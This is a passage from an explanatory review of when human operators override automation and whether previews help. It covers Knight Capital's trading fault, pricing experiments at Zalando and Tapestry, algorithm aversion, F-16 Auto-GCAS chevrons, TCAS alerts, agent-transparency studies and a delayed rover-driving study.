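The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the fault and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which the eighth server still had.

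Power Peg originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and didn't test Power Peg again. When flagged customer orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg therefore kept sending out orders after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in response to 212 customer orders.

While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so they began to make the same error as the eighth. If the servers shared the flagged orders equally, the change raised the proportion that went wrong from one in eight to all.

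Knight removed the new code from seven servers that were working correctly. Judged by what people could have known, this was a mistaken override, because Knight had evidence of a different cause. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The mistake was understandable, since the trouble started on the day the new code went into use.

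A dry run, which computes the changes an action would make without making them, could have exposed the danger. Staff could have run one flagged test order through the older code, disconnected from the market, and counted the orders it produced. The Starliner team needed the same kind of preview when it removed a step from the capsule's script.

Disconnecting the router would have been safer because it would predictably have stopped any further orders from reaching the market. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Senior staff had seen large positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market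 access.

### What retailers found when they blocked overrides

Neither of these market failures shows how much overrides usually cost. To measure that, a company has to randomly allow some overrides and block others, then compare the results.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, ran an experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced profitability. But merchants did better than the tool on products with growing sales, and worse on mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that a new product has little sales history for the tool to use, whereas merchants may know why customers have begun to ask for it.

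Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, ran two larger experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer based in Europe. Its software sets most prices in two steps:

1. It forecasts each product's weekly sales in each country at 15 possible discounts.
2. It chooses the discounts that should earn the most profit, within limits such as a maximum price change from one week to the next.

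Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, see the software's discounts and can replace them with larger ones. The software sets a separate discount for each country, while the managers pick a single discount for all countries. Other managers then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. During the study, these overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

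The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The researchers ranked the managers' overrides by comparing the profit margin the software predicted at the manager's price with the margin it predicted at its own price. To limit the risk to the business, they included only the less promising half of the overrides. They then blocked these overrides for a random half of the product groups, without telling the managers.

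The second experiment had no such selection. It lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. The table shows what happened to products whose overrides the researchers blocked.

| Effect of blocking the override | Less promising half only | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Number sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

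The 237% looks large partly because profits under the managers' prices were thin. Suppose a shirt costs the company €19.30. At the manager's price of €20, the company sells 100 shirts and makes a profit of €70. At €26, it sells only 35 but makes about €235, more than three times as much.

The overall result combines good and bad overrides. When the researchers split them at the midpoint of the ranking, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit, as in the first experiment, but this time the difference could have been due to chance. Zalando would therefore lose money by banning all overrides, but could gain by blocking those ranked worst using its own forecast.

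Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, and both experiments were short. Managers often gave discounts to clear excess stock, and if a blocked discount leaves shirts unsold, the company may have to sell them even more cheaply at the end of the season. Two weeks of results could therefore make the managers' decisions look worse than they were.

Managers told the researchers that they distrusted the algorithm partly because it lacked transparency, which is some evidence that opacity contributes to overrides. But the managers could already see the exact price before they changed it, so a preview of the price alone would have told them nothing new. They couldn't see how the algorithm had arrived at that price, or perhaps how their own discount would perform in each country.

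### Information only the operator has

Retailers keep people involved partly because software can make absurd mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall an algorithm that priced a textbook at $23 million and another failure that put thousands of products on sale for a penny. Anyone can catch errors like these, but improving on a price that looks reasonable takes more knowledge.

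Zalando's category managers follow fashion closely and may notice a new style before it affects sales. Their better overrides, like the car-parts merchants' success with growing products, may have come from information the software lacked. Neither experiment recorded what people knew when they overrode the software, so some of these successes may have other causes.

Another cause is that engineers deliberately restrict the software. Suppose a coat needs a 50% discount to sell, but the algorithm may move only from 10% to 20% this week. The algorithm's best allowed choice is then 20%, but a manager can go straight to 50% and is right to do so. Huelden and colleagues think this restriction helps explain why the company's own forecast can be used to identify a good override even though the pricing algorithm didn't choose that price itself.

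In a study of hotel pricing by Garcia and colleagues (2023), cited by Huelden and colleagues, managers had private information, or thought they did, but did not necessarily set better prices than the software recommended. People may also apply what they know inconsistently. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices. The salespeople received recommendations from their own models and could adjust their prices. According to Huelden and colleagues, this raised profits, even though the models had learned only from the salespeople themselves.

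A company can use such results to decide where to allow overrides. Suppose merchants gain $4 per override on growing products and lose $3 on mature ones, and a quarter of their overrides are on growing products. The average override then loses $1.25, but the company would do better to allow overrides on growing products and require a reason for those on mature ones than to ban them all.

### Algorithm aversion

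Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, people were paid more for accurate forecasts of how well business school applicants would do as students. They chose in advance whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. People who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

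These participants turned away from the model after seeing more of what it did. If people rejected automation because it was opaque, seeing more should have made them rely on it more. An operator who sees every planned action will also see more of the automation's errors, so a preview could make people override more unless they can also see how often they would have been wrong themselves.

Algorithm aversion is a mistake only if the algorithm is still the better choice. In the experiments, participants abandoned the model after it made the kind of mistakes any forecaster makes. The 2007 fund managers also abandoned models after seeing them fail, but the losses were large enough to suggest that conditions had changed.

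The same three researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and it mattered little how large an adjustment they could make. The adjustments might make individual forecasts worse but still lower the average error, because more people use the model. Suppose people miss by 20 points on their own, the model by 15, and the model with small adjustments by 15.5. If 40% of people accept the model as it stands, the average error is 18 points. If 75% accept it when they can adjust it, the average falls to about 16.6.

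Allowing only small adjustments also limits the damage from mistaken overrides, as the Boost setting does for insulin. Zalando's managers, by contrast, could apply a large discount in every country at once.

### When people follow the algorithm they can't interpret

The strongest challenge to the idea that opacity causes overrides comes from a study at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared an algorithm that staff could interpret with one they could not. Both recommended how many of each product to send to each store, and staff made the final decision. When staff felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they could not interpret, and their results were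 better.

Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes the two algorithms, each of which supplied recommendations for half of the decisions. The interpretable one took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. If sales were 10, 20 and 30, with weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, it would forecast 23, and anyone could check the sum. The other used machine learning on 16 weeks of sales, along with promotions, holidays and other information.

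DeStefano and colleagues then interviewed 14 people, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple algorithm recommended something unexpected, staff looked for the reason and often made up a story about what had gone wrong. They then overruled the recommendation because they overestimated how well they understood the situation. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

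The interviews also revealed a rival explanation. Staff knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning algorithm, and this reassured them when they were unsure. DeStefano and colleagues think both causes mattered. The experiment can't separate them, because the harder-to-interpret algorithm was also the one colleagues had worked on.

The algorithms differed in another way that could have affected trust. Anyone who understood the simple one knew that it didn't account for holidays or promotions. That was a sensible reason to doubt it before a holiday, even if staff then corrected it badly. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same recommendations from the same algorithm, explain how it works to only one group, and tell both the same thing about who built it.

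Even with these doubts, the Tapestry result is strong evidence against the general claim that people override automation because they don't understand it. The staff were experienced and were making real decisions, and greater understanding went with more overrides and worse results. The result also fits the experiments on sepsis treatment, in which explanations barely changed what doctors prescribed.

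The experiment can't show whether hiding the next action would have led to more overrides or fewer, because both algorithms showed staff a recommended quantity before anything left the warehouse. The algorithms differed in how easily staff could work out the reason for the recommendation. As in the Zalando experiments, people overrode actions they could see in advance.

Accepting more recommendations helped at Tapestry because the recommendations were good. If a software fault had doubled every quantity sent to one store, staff who felt unable to question the algorithm might have accepted the wrong quantities. The Tapestry result therefore doesn't imply that companies should make their algorithms harder to understand.

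Experience at Zara, another fashion company, suggests that the kind of information matters. Its managers used software that recommended prices during clearance sales, and most were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, reports that Zara later changed its screens to show managers the revenue they had achieved in a more easily interpreted form. The managers who had overridden the software most then began to follow it more. Zara's managers were seeing the results of their own decisions, whereas Tapestry's staff had been shown how a formula worked, which they could dispute.

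## Aircraft collision avoidance: showing when the automation will act

Tapestry's staff had time to question a recommended quantity before anything left the warehouse, but a pilot about to hit the ground has only seconds. *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) reports that ground collisions are the leading cause of lost F-16 fighters and F-16 pilots. Often the aircraft is working properly, but the pilot is disoriented or has passed out in a hard turn. In 2014 the US Air Force began using a system that takes control when a crash is imminent, pulls up and hands control back. This is the reverse of what worried shuttle crews, who feared having to take over from the automation at the last moment.

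### How the system decides to act

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) works:

1. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. It projects the aircraft's path over that map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby terrain, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
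4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control once the danger has passed.

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which doesn't help an unconscious pilot. They also gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off. A study of fighter and attack aircraft in 2005–06 found that the rate of crashes into the ground had not changed despite many ground warning systems.

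Pilots did not welcome the automatic system either. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of military research slides from 2017, describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" during the development of Auto-GCAS, which began in the 1980s. The slides also report four confirmed saves. Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so it protects only those who leave it on.

### The nuisance budget

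The designers had three aims for the system, in order of priority: to avoid harming the pilot or aircraft, to avoid interfering with the mission, and to avoid collisions. To meet the second aim, they needed to know how early an automatic recovery could begin without annoying pilots.

Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The pilots accepted a recovery that used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would still clear the ground. Engineers call this 1.5-second window the nuisance budget.

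Previous efforts set the limit by height above the ground. But a jet descending at 100 metres a second loses 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 20 metres a second loses 30. A fixed height that suits the faster descent would trigger far too early in the slower one.

Because the system acted this late, it rarely contradicted pilots, and they were less inclined to switch it off. An alert pilot who can see the ground will normally have pulled up before it activates. Koltai, Ho and colleagues report in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that test pilots told them the system did not activate sooner than they would have acted themselves.

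If a pilot takes two seconds to react, a warning must sound at least two seconds before the last possible moment to start the recovery, which is already earlier than pilots will tolerate. Automation that flies the recovery itself avoids this delay, but it leaves little margin for error, because inaccuracies in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery must all fit within 1.5 seconds.

### What the chevrons show

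The F-16's head-up display projects symbols onto glass in front of the pilot. When Auto-GCAS detects a possible collision, two chevrons (arrowheads) appear at the left and right of the display. They move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the automatic pull-up begins.

The chevrons show when the system will act. They don't need to show what it will do, because the manoeuvre is always the same and pilots know it from training. A pilot who sees the chevrons closing can pull up before the system does and keep control of the aircraft.

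The chevrons do not show the system's reasons, such as which ridge it predicts the aircraft will hit. If the map put a hill in the wrong place, the chevrons would close just as they would for a real hill. The cue can prevent surprise, but it does little to help a pilot tell whether an activation is correct. The pilot has to look outside or check other instruments to judge that.

### What pilots said built their trust

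Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, report interviews with 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots' trust depended most on the system's ability to avoid false alarms, and next on its reliability. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before, and the pilots had seen it perform well in tests. Lyons and colleagues then list the chevrons, which helped pilots anticipate the system, and the manoeuvre, which matched how pilots learn to pull up, without saying which of the two mattered more.

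By this account the preview helped, but less than making the automation act at the right time. The interviews can't show how much each feature contributed, because nobody compared pilots who had the chevrons with pilots who didn't. The test pilots had also helped develop the system, which may have made them more favourable to it.

Eleven of the pilots drew how their trust had changed relative to what they thought the system could do. Most began by trusting it too little and ended close to the right level, though still slightly cautious. This fits calibrated trust, but the pilots were judging both their own trust and the system's ability.

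Some reasons for distrust were unrelated to the display. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, but the aircraft involved did not have it. Several pilots thought the system was good for their colleagues but unnecessary for themselves. Judging by the pasteuriser experiments, a pilot that self-confident might switch off even a system they consider reliable.

A programme of interviews and surveys from 2015 to 2018 later sampled about 500 pilots who flew the F-16 in ordinary service, according to a presentation published by the National Academies. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews. Pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. Their trust grew as the system performed reliably and saved lives, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. The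 system's activations did not damage its reputation, which the researchers had not expected.

Richardson surveyed 142 operational pilots soon after Auto-GCAS entered service. The results supported a model that relates pilots' use of the system to how useful and easy to use they found it. The model did not separate the effect of the chevrons from that of the whole system.

### Flying closer to the ground

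The test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Those who tested aircraft during development typically wanted them off, while those who tested for operational use typically wanted them on. Supporters said the chevrons showed pilots what was coming and let them act before the automation did. Opponents feared that pilots would use them to gauge how close they could get to the ground.

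Some evidence suggested that the system itself, with or without the cue, could encourage pilots to take risks. Three of the 15 pilots said that having Auto-GCAS would change the way they flew, and one said he had felt more comfortable flying lower with it. Koltai and colleagues suggest that fighter pilots look for an advantage in every tool they have. The system's designers had assumed that pilots would fly as they had before.

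An earlier simulator test makes the worry about the chevrons plausible. *Head-up display symbology for ground collision avoidance*, Billingsley's 1999 MIT thesis, compared four warning displays. Twelve people flew a simulated T-38, a military training jet, with no view of the ground. For about 30 seconds after each alert, they tried to hold a set height, clear of the terrain but low enough to avoid enemy radar.

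| Display | What it showed | Crashes | Time at the right height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-X | A cross, much like the standard military warning, until the aircraft was safe | 1 in 5 runs | 40% |
| Chevrons | Two arrowheads that slid together as danger grew | 1 in 12 runs | 70% |
| Mountain | A symbol that rose as danger grew | 1 in 12 runs | 80% |
| Highway | A surface drawn in perspective at the desired height | 1 in 50 runs | 90% |

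The crash rate was about 20% with the near-standard symbol and 8% with the chevrons. But the participants flew the recovery themselves, so these figures can't show whether chevrons make pilots more willing to let automation act. They do show that chevrons help people fly low without hitting the ground, which is the use that worried the test pilots. The highway worked best because it showed where to fly, while the chevrons showed only how urgent the danger was.

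In later interviews with operational pilots, Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons had the potential to change how pilots flew on operations, but interviews can't measure how low pilots flew. Koltai and colleagues had proposed a direct test, in which some pilots would fly a simulator with the chevrons and others without, and researchers would compare their altitudes with those they had flown before.

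Pilots would have to take far more risks to cancel out the benefit of Auto-GCAS. Suppose pilots without the system would have 100 crashes of this kind, and the system prevents 98 of them. Pilots would have to get into 50 times as many dangerous situations to have 100 crashes again. However, the 98% target came from past accidents, when pilots flew without the system. If the system prevented only 80% of the crashes that deliberate low flying would cause, a fivefold increase in dangerous situations would be enough.

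### When the pilot and the alert use different rules

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend. It relies on the pilot to begin carrying out the command within five seconds. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites a survey in which pilots said they had deliberately not followed 24.7% of TCAS commands.

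Some of those pilots may have been right. A companion paper, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (1997), explains that pilots sometimes disregarded a command because they could see the other aircraft or had learned its intentions from air traffic control. Doctors who override medication alerts also often have information the software lacks.

Pritchett and Hansman studied the problem in simulated landings on parallel runways in poor visibility, where another aircraft may stray across with little warning. In their first experiment, airline pilots failed to carry out the displayed TCAS manoeuvre in 155 of 382 cases, or about 40%. Near-misses were more frequent in those cases. Many pilots turned away and may have thought this made a climb or descent unnecessary. Others may have tried to obey but climbed or descended too slowly, so some of the 155 cases may not have been deliberate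 overrides.

Some displays gave pilots a better view of the traffic by adding a marker that showed where an aircraft on the other approach should be. All the pilots liked the marker, but those with these displays followed the avoidance commands significantly less often and had more near-misses. Pritchett and Hansman suspect the marker encouraged pilots to judge danger by how far the other aircraft had strayed sideways.

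A second experiment tested this idea without automatic alerts. Nineteen people, 11 of them students who had never flown, pressed a button when they thought the other aircraft was straying towards them. On average they reacted when it was about 1,350 feet to the side, whether it was approaching quickly or slowly. TCAS instead estimates the time left before a collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed.

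These two rules can disagree sharply. Suppose an alert sounds 15 seconds before a collision, and all the movement is sideways.

| Closing speed | Distance when the alert sounds | Distance when the person reacts | Time left when the person reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 feet per second | 3,000 feet | 1,350 feet | About 7 seconds |
| 50 feet per second | 750 feet | 1,350 feet | 27 seconds |

When another aircraft approaches quickly, the alert sounds while that aircraft still seems a safe distance away. A pilot who waits for the danger to become obvious loses more than half the available time. In the experiment, 42% of reactions in these fast approaches came too late for any of six possible manoeuvres to work.

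Two of the five displays projected the other aircraft's position 15 seconds ahead, but participants judged the danger the same way with all five. Showing people a forecast therefore did not ensure that they used it.

### Showing the alert's own rule

The third experiment tested whether people would agree with an alert more often if they could see the rule behind it. Pritchett and Hansman used two rules. One triggered an alert when an aircraft entered a fixed strip between the two approach paths. This rule was close to how people had judged the danger themselves, but it could trigger an alert needlessly or too late. The other, developed at MIT, triggered an alert when the calculated chance of a collision became too high. The display showed this rule as a zone that changed shape with the other aircraft's heading, speed and bank.

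Twelve people took part, none of them airline crew. Each saw three displays, one showing the strip, one the zone and one neither. They used each display with alerts based on the strip, with alerts based on the zone and with no alerts. Each combination had four traffic situations, making 36 runs. Participants could follow the alerts or use their own judgement.

Without alerts, people reacted closer to the time set by whichever rule the display showed. Both effects were statistically significant. So the display changed how people judged the danger, and it could draw them towards the worse rule as well as the better one.

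With alerts based on the MIT rule, people reacted soonest after the alert when the display showed the matching zone, and their timing differed most from the alert's when it showed the strip instead. These differences were not statistically significant because reactions varied too much. With alerts based on the strip, showing either rule brought reactions significantly closer in time to the alert. Even with the zone displayed, participants did not consistently react well enough to avoid a collision.

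The zone shows when an alert will sound, since a pilot can watch the other aircraft approach the zone's edge. Because it also shows the reason for the alert, the experiment can't establish whether showing only the timing, as the F-16's chevrons do, would have helped.

The two projects dealt with disagreement between people and automation in opposite ways. Auto-GCAS engineers fitted the automation's timing to pilots' judgement, which worked because test pilots had a good sense of when they needed to pull up. On parallel approaches, people often judged the danger badly, and an alert that matched their judgement would sometimes come too late, so Pritchett and Hansman tried to change people's judgement instead.

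Pilots may check an alert even if they end up obeying it, and checking takes time. Pritchett and Hansman point out that alerts for rare dangers give pilots few chances to see the system be right, and that false alarms lower trust further. Showing the rule behind an alert could make checking faster, but only if pilots can understand the rule at a glance. Some systems use logic too complex for that, and Pritchett and Hansman suggest this may limit where designers can rely on pilots to follow alerts.

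## Experiments that vary how much of the plan operators see

Pritchett and Hansman varied how much of an alert's rule people could see and measured how they reacted. Other researchers have since run similar experiments with software agents that recommend plans or take over tasks, giving operators more information about the agent in some trials than in others. Operators given more information often make better decisions, sometimes with no extra workload. But in many of these experiments everyone could see the proposed action, and only the reasons and forecasts varied, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of hiding the next action than they first appear.

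### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a display can show about an agent into three levels. The levels are based on a theory that people keep track of a changing situation by noticing its elements, understanding what those elements mean together and predicting what will happen next.

| Level | What the display shows | Example for a surveillance drone |
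|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | Drone 3 is over the harbour and will fly to the north pier |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits on its choices | Drone 1 is closer but low on fuel |
| 3 | The predicted result and how uncertain it is | Drone 3 should arrive in six minutes, with a 20% chance that fog blocks its view |

Showing operators only the drone's reasons does not tell them what it will do next. A level 1 display does so only if it states the proposed action as well as the drone's present position. Level 3 adds the action's expected effect, so an action preview draws on levels 1 and 3. Chen and colleagues think these two levels may be enough when an operator has little time.

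They also use signal detection theory to score operators' decisions. They count accepting right advice as a hit, whereas the formulas given earlier count overriding a wrong action as a hit. This difference reverses the sign of the bias but doesn't change sensitivity. Their scheme has a fifth outcome, in which the operator overrides a wrong action but replaces it with another wrong one. An operator might, for example, notice the fog, cancel drone 3 and send drone 1, which then runs out of fuel. A preview of the agent's plan would not reveal that mistake, but a what-if tool like the MPC Elucidator's could.

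Chen and colleagues expect that a good display should lower trust in an unreliable agent. Higher trust is therefore not evidence that a display works. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), people rated a robot teammate as more trustworthy when they could see the branching rules it used to choose its actions. Their ratings of workload and of how smoothly they worked with the robot did not differ significantly.

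### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three levels of transparency on people who directed a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions at each level, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight because of outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

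The agent recommended plans at every level, so uncertainty about what it proposed can't explain the improvement. The type of error may help explain it. An operator who knows what the commander wants can catch a plan that ignores it, especially if the display lists what the agent took into account. The same list would be less useful if a faulty sensor had misled both the agent and the operator.

Performance could also rise because operators accept more advice. Suppose an operator rejects two of the five right plans and one of the three wrong ones. The operator makes four correct decisions out of eight, but would make five by accepting every plan.

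In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) studied both kinds of error. Participants chose the best vehicle for each mission with help from a recommender, which was right about two-thirds of the time for some participants and about nine-tenths of the time for others. A more transparent display made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload. It also eliminated the extra disuse that came with the less reliable recommender, but it did not reduce the extra misuse that came with the more reliable one.

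This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether showing people more reduces mistaken overrides. A fuller display reduced them where people had the most reason to be suspicious. Where the recommender was usually right, people still let its occasional errors through, probably because they checked less. Much automation in use is similarly reliable, so a fuller display may do little to stop operators from approving recommendations without checking them. Participants always saw which vehicle the recommender had picked, so the benefit again came from something other than learning its proposed action.

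*Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes simulations in which an agent suggested new routes for a convoy while the operator also watched for threats. Concise text about the agent's reasoning helped operators avoid relying too much on the agent, but superfluous information made their performance worse. In a related experiment where operators had more information about their surroundings, seeing the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, perhaps because they could already judge the routes for themselves.

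*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews 17 experiments and finds a similar pattern. Transparency tended to improve performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, but results varied with the task and the display. In the nuclear control room trials, for example, the benefits did not carry over to automation that carried out procedures.

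*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review of a wider range of AI systems, covers 20 papers on explanations, which averaged 285 participants. In several, explanations increased trust and reliance. In others, they slowed people down, left trust unchanged or added mental effort, particularly when people received several types of explanation at once.

Explanations may be most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent's help. They did worse when the diagnosis was highly uncertain, but more advanced explanations were particularly effective in those cases. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compared types of explanation in a simulator where conditions keep changing, assessing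 performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Both studies examine how to explain an AI's output, so they bear on level 2 more than on action previews.

### Army pilots with and without a workload panel

Some automation takes over tasks when it estimates that a person is overloaded. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated version with 24 US Army pilots. Each pilot did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. The software automated a task when the pilot's estimated workload rose above an upper threshold, and returned a task to the pilot when the estimate fell below a lower one.

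The pilots completed four ten-minute sessions. In two, a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds, and gave pilots some control over how the software made its decisions. In the other two, pilots saw only the switches that turned automation on and off. Within each pair, the software suggested changes in one session and made them without asking in the other.

The report's summary concludes that the panel increased workload and made pilots worse at handling several tasks and at predicting what would happen next. It recommends hiding such information by default. But the averages in the same report mostly contradict those conclusions.

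| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65 | 67 |
| Accuracy in predicting what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy in understanding the present situation | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Workload as pilots rated it, out of 100 | 61 | 61 |

Pilots with the panel did significantly better on the first three measures and significantly worse on the fourth. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly.

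The summary's mistake probably came from a reversed sign. Vogl and colleagues negated the performance scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. They then combined these scores with others and seem to have read a high result as good performance. They seem to have made a similar mistake with the prediction scores, which counted negatively in another combined measure. The data therefore do not support hiding the panel, although the panel may have drawn some attention away from the current situation.

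The panel let pilots see when the workload estimate was approaching a threshold, so they could tell that a change was coming but not which task the software would choose. Since the panel also let pilots adjust the software, the experiment can't show which feature helped them predict better.

The study also cannot show whether the panel reduced mistaken overrides. The automation did most tasks well enough to score about 80%, slightly better than a novice, so a pilot who could do better by hand had good reason to reject a suggestion. Vogl and colleagues measured how much pilots used the automation, but not how often they accepted good suggestions or rejected bad ones.

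Having the software ask first made a clearer difference. Pilots' accuracy in understanding the present situation averaged 0.84 when the software made suggestions and 0.64 when it acted without asking. Part of this gap may come from a question about which tasks had recently been under automatic control, which is easier to remember for pilots who made that choice themselves. Pilots also spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had chosen to automate it. The researchers interpret this as trust, but the automation made errors, and pilots who watched it less could have missed more of them.

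### Driving a robot with a 2.56-second delay

The experiment that most clearly isolates the effect of previewing motion involved remote driving. A signal takes at least 2.56 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so someone steering a lunar rover from Earth can't immediately see the result. Drivers often cope by making a small move, waiting to see what happened, and then moving again.

Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, had 24 beginners steer a simulated rover to a target under this delay. Each person used four displays, in varying order, with up to five minutes to reach the target each time:

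- The baseline showed only the delayed video.
- The network display added moving blocks that showed when each key press would take effect.
- The path display drew lines over the ground where the rover should go, given the commands already sent.
- The envelope display drew a cone around that path to show how far slipping wheels or rough ground could push the rover off it.

| Display | Average time (seconds) | Median number of long pauses | Mental demand, out of 20 | Failed to finish |
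|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 199 | 5 | 13.2 | 2 of 24 |
| Network | 204 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 4 of 24 |
| Path | 138 | 1 | 7.3 | 0 of 24 |
| Envelope | 185 | 1 | 9.3 | 2 of 24 |

The path display cut the median time from 210 seconds to 135. It also reduced mental demand and the number of long pauses. The envelope display reduced mental demand, but its effects on time and pauses were too inconsistent to be statistically significant. The network display made no measurable difference.

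Cardinaels and colleagues estimate that each long pause added about four seconds. Drivers paused about four fewer times on average with the path display than with the baseline, which would account for only about 16 of the 60 seconds saved. The path probably also helped them in other ways, such as by letting them plan turns earlier.

The right content for a preview depends on what the operator can't work out unaided. Drivers needed to know where the rover would end up, but the network display showed only the timing of each command. They had to work out the command's effect on the rover's position themselves, which several found tiring or distracting. The F-16's chevrons can show timing alone because pilots already know the manoeuvre.

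However, the path showed the consequences of the driver's own commands. The rover had no plan of its own, so the driver had no automation to override, and the study did not measure trust. Like the swarm experiments, it is good evidence that a forecast helps people give commands, but only indirect evidence about how they supervise automation.

The envelope might help a supervisor more than a driver. One participant said it showed whether the rover could hit a rock, which matters more for deciding whether to stop the rover than for steering it. To test this, researchers could let a rover choose its own route, make it occasionally head towards a hazard, and count supervisors' needless stops and missed hazards with each display.

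The accuracy of the preview would matter more in such a test. The path display assumed perfect conditions, with no wheel slip, and the simulation kept deviations small enough for a fair comparison. On looser ground, the rover could drift far from the displayed path. Cardinaels and colleagues suggest continuously updating the path from the rover's sensors and shortening or fading the less certain parts. A supervisor could then see how far ahead to trust the preview.

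### Telling people before or after the action

A preview must come before the action, but many explanations come afterwards. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel et al., 2019) compared the two. Thirty-two people rode in a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards or not at all. People trusted the car more and preferred it more strongly when it explained its actions beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Since the study measured attitudes, it can't show whether an early explanation helps people decide when to intervene.

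The content of an early message can matter as much as its timing. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested messages that came just before a simulated car braked automatically. Some of the 64 drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead") and some heard both. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better, and drivers preferred that message. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

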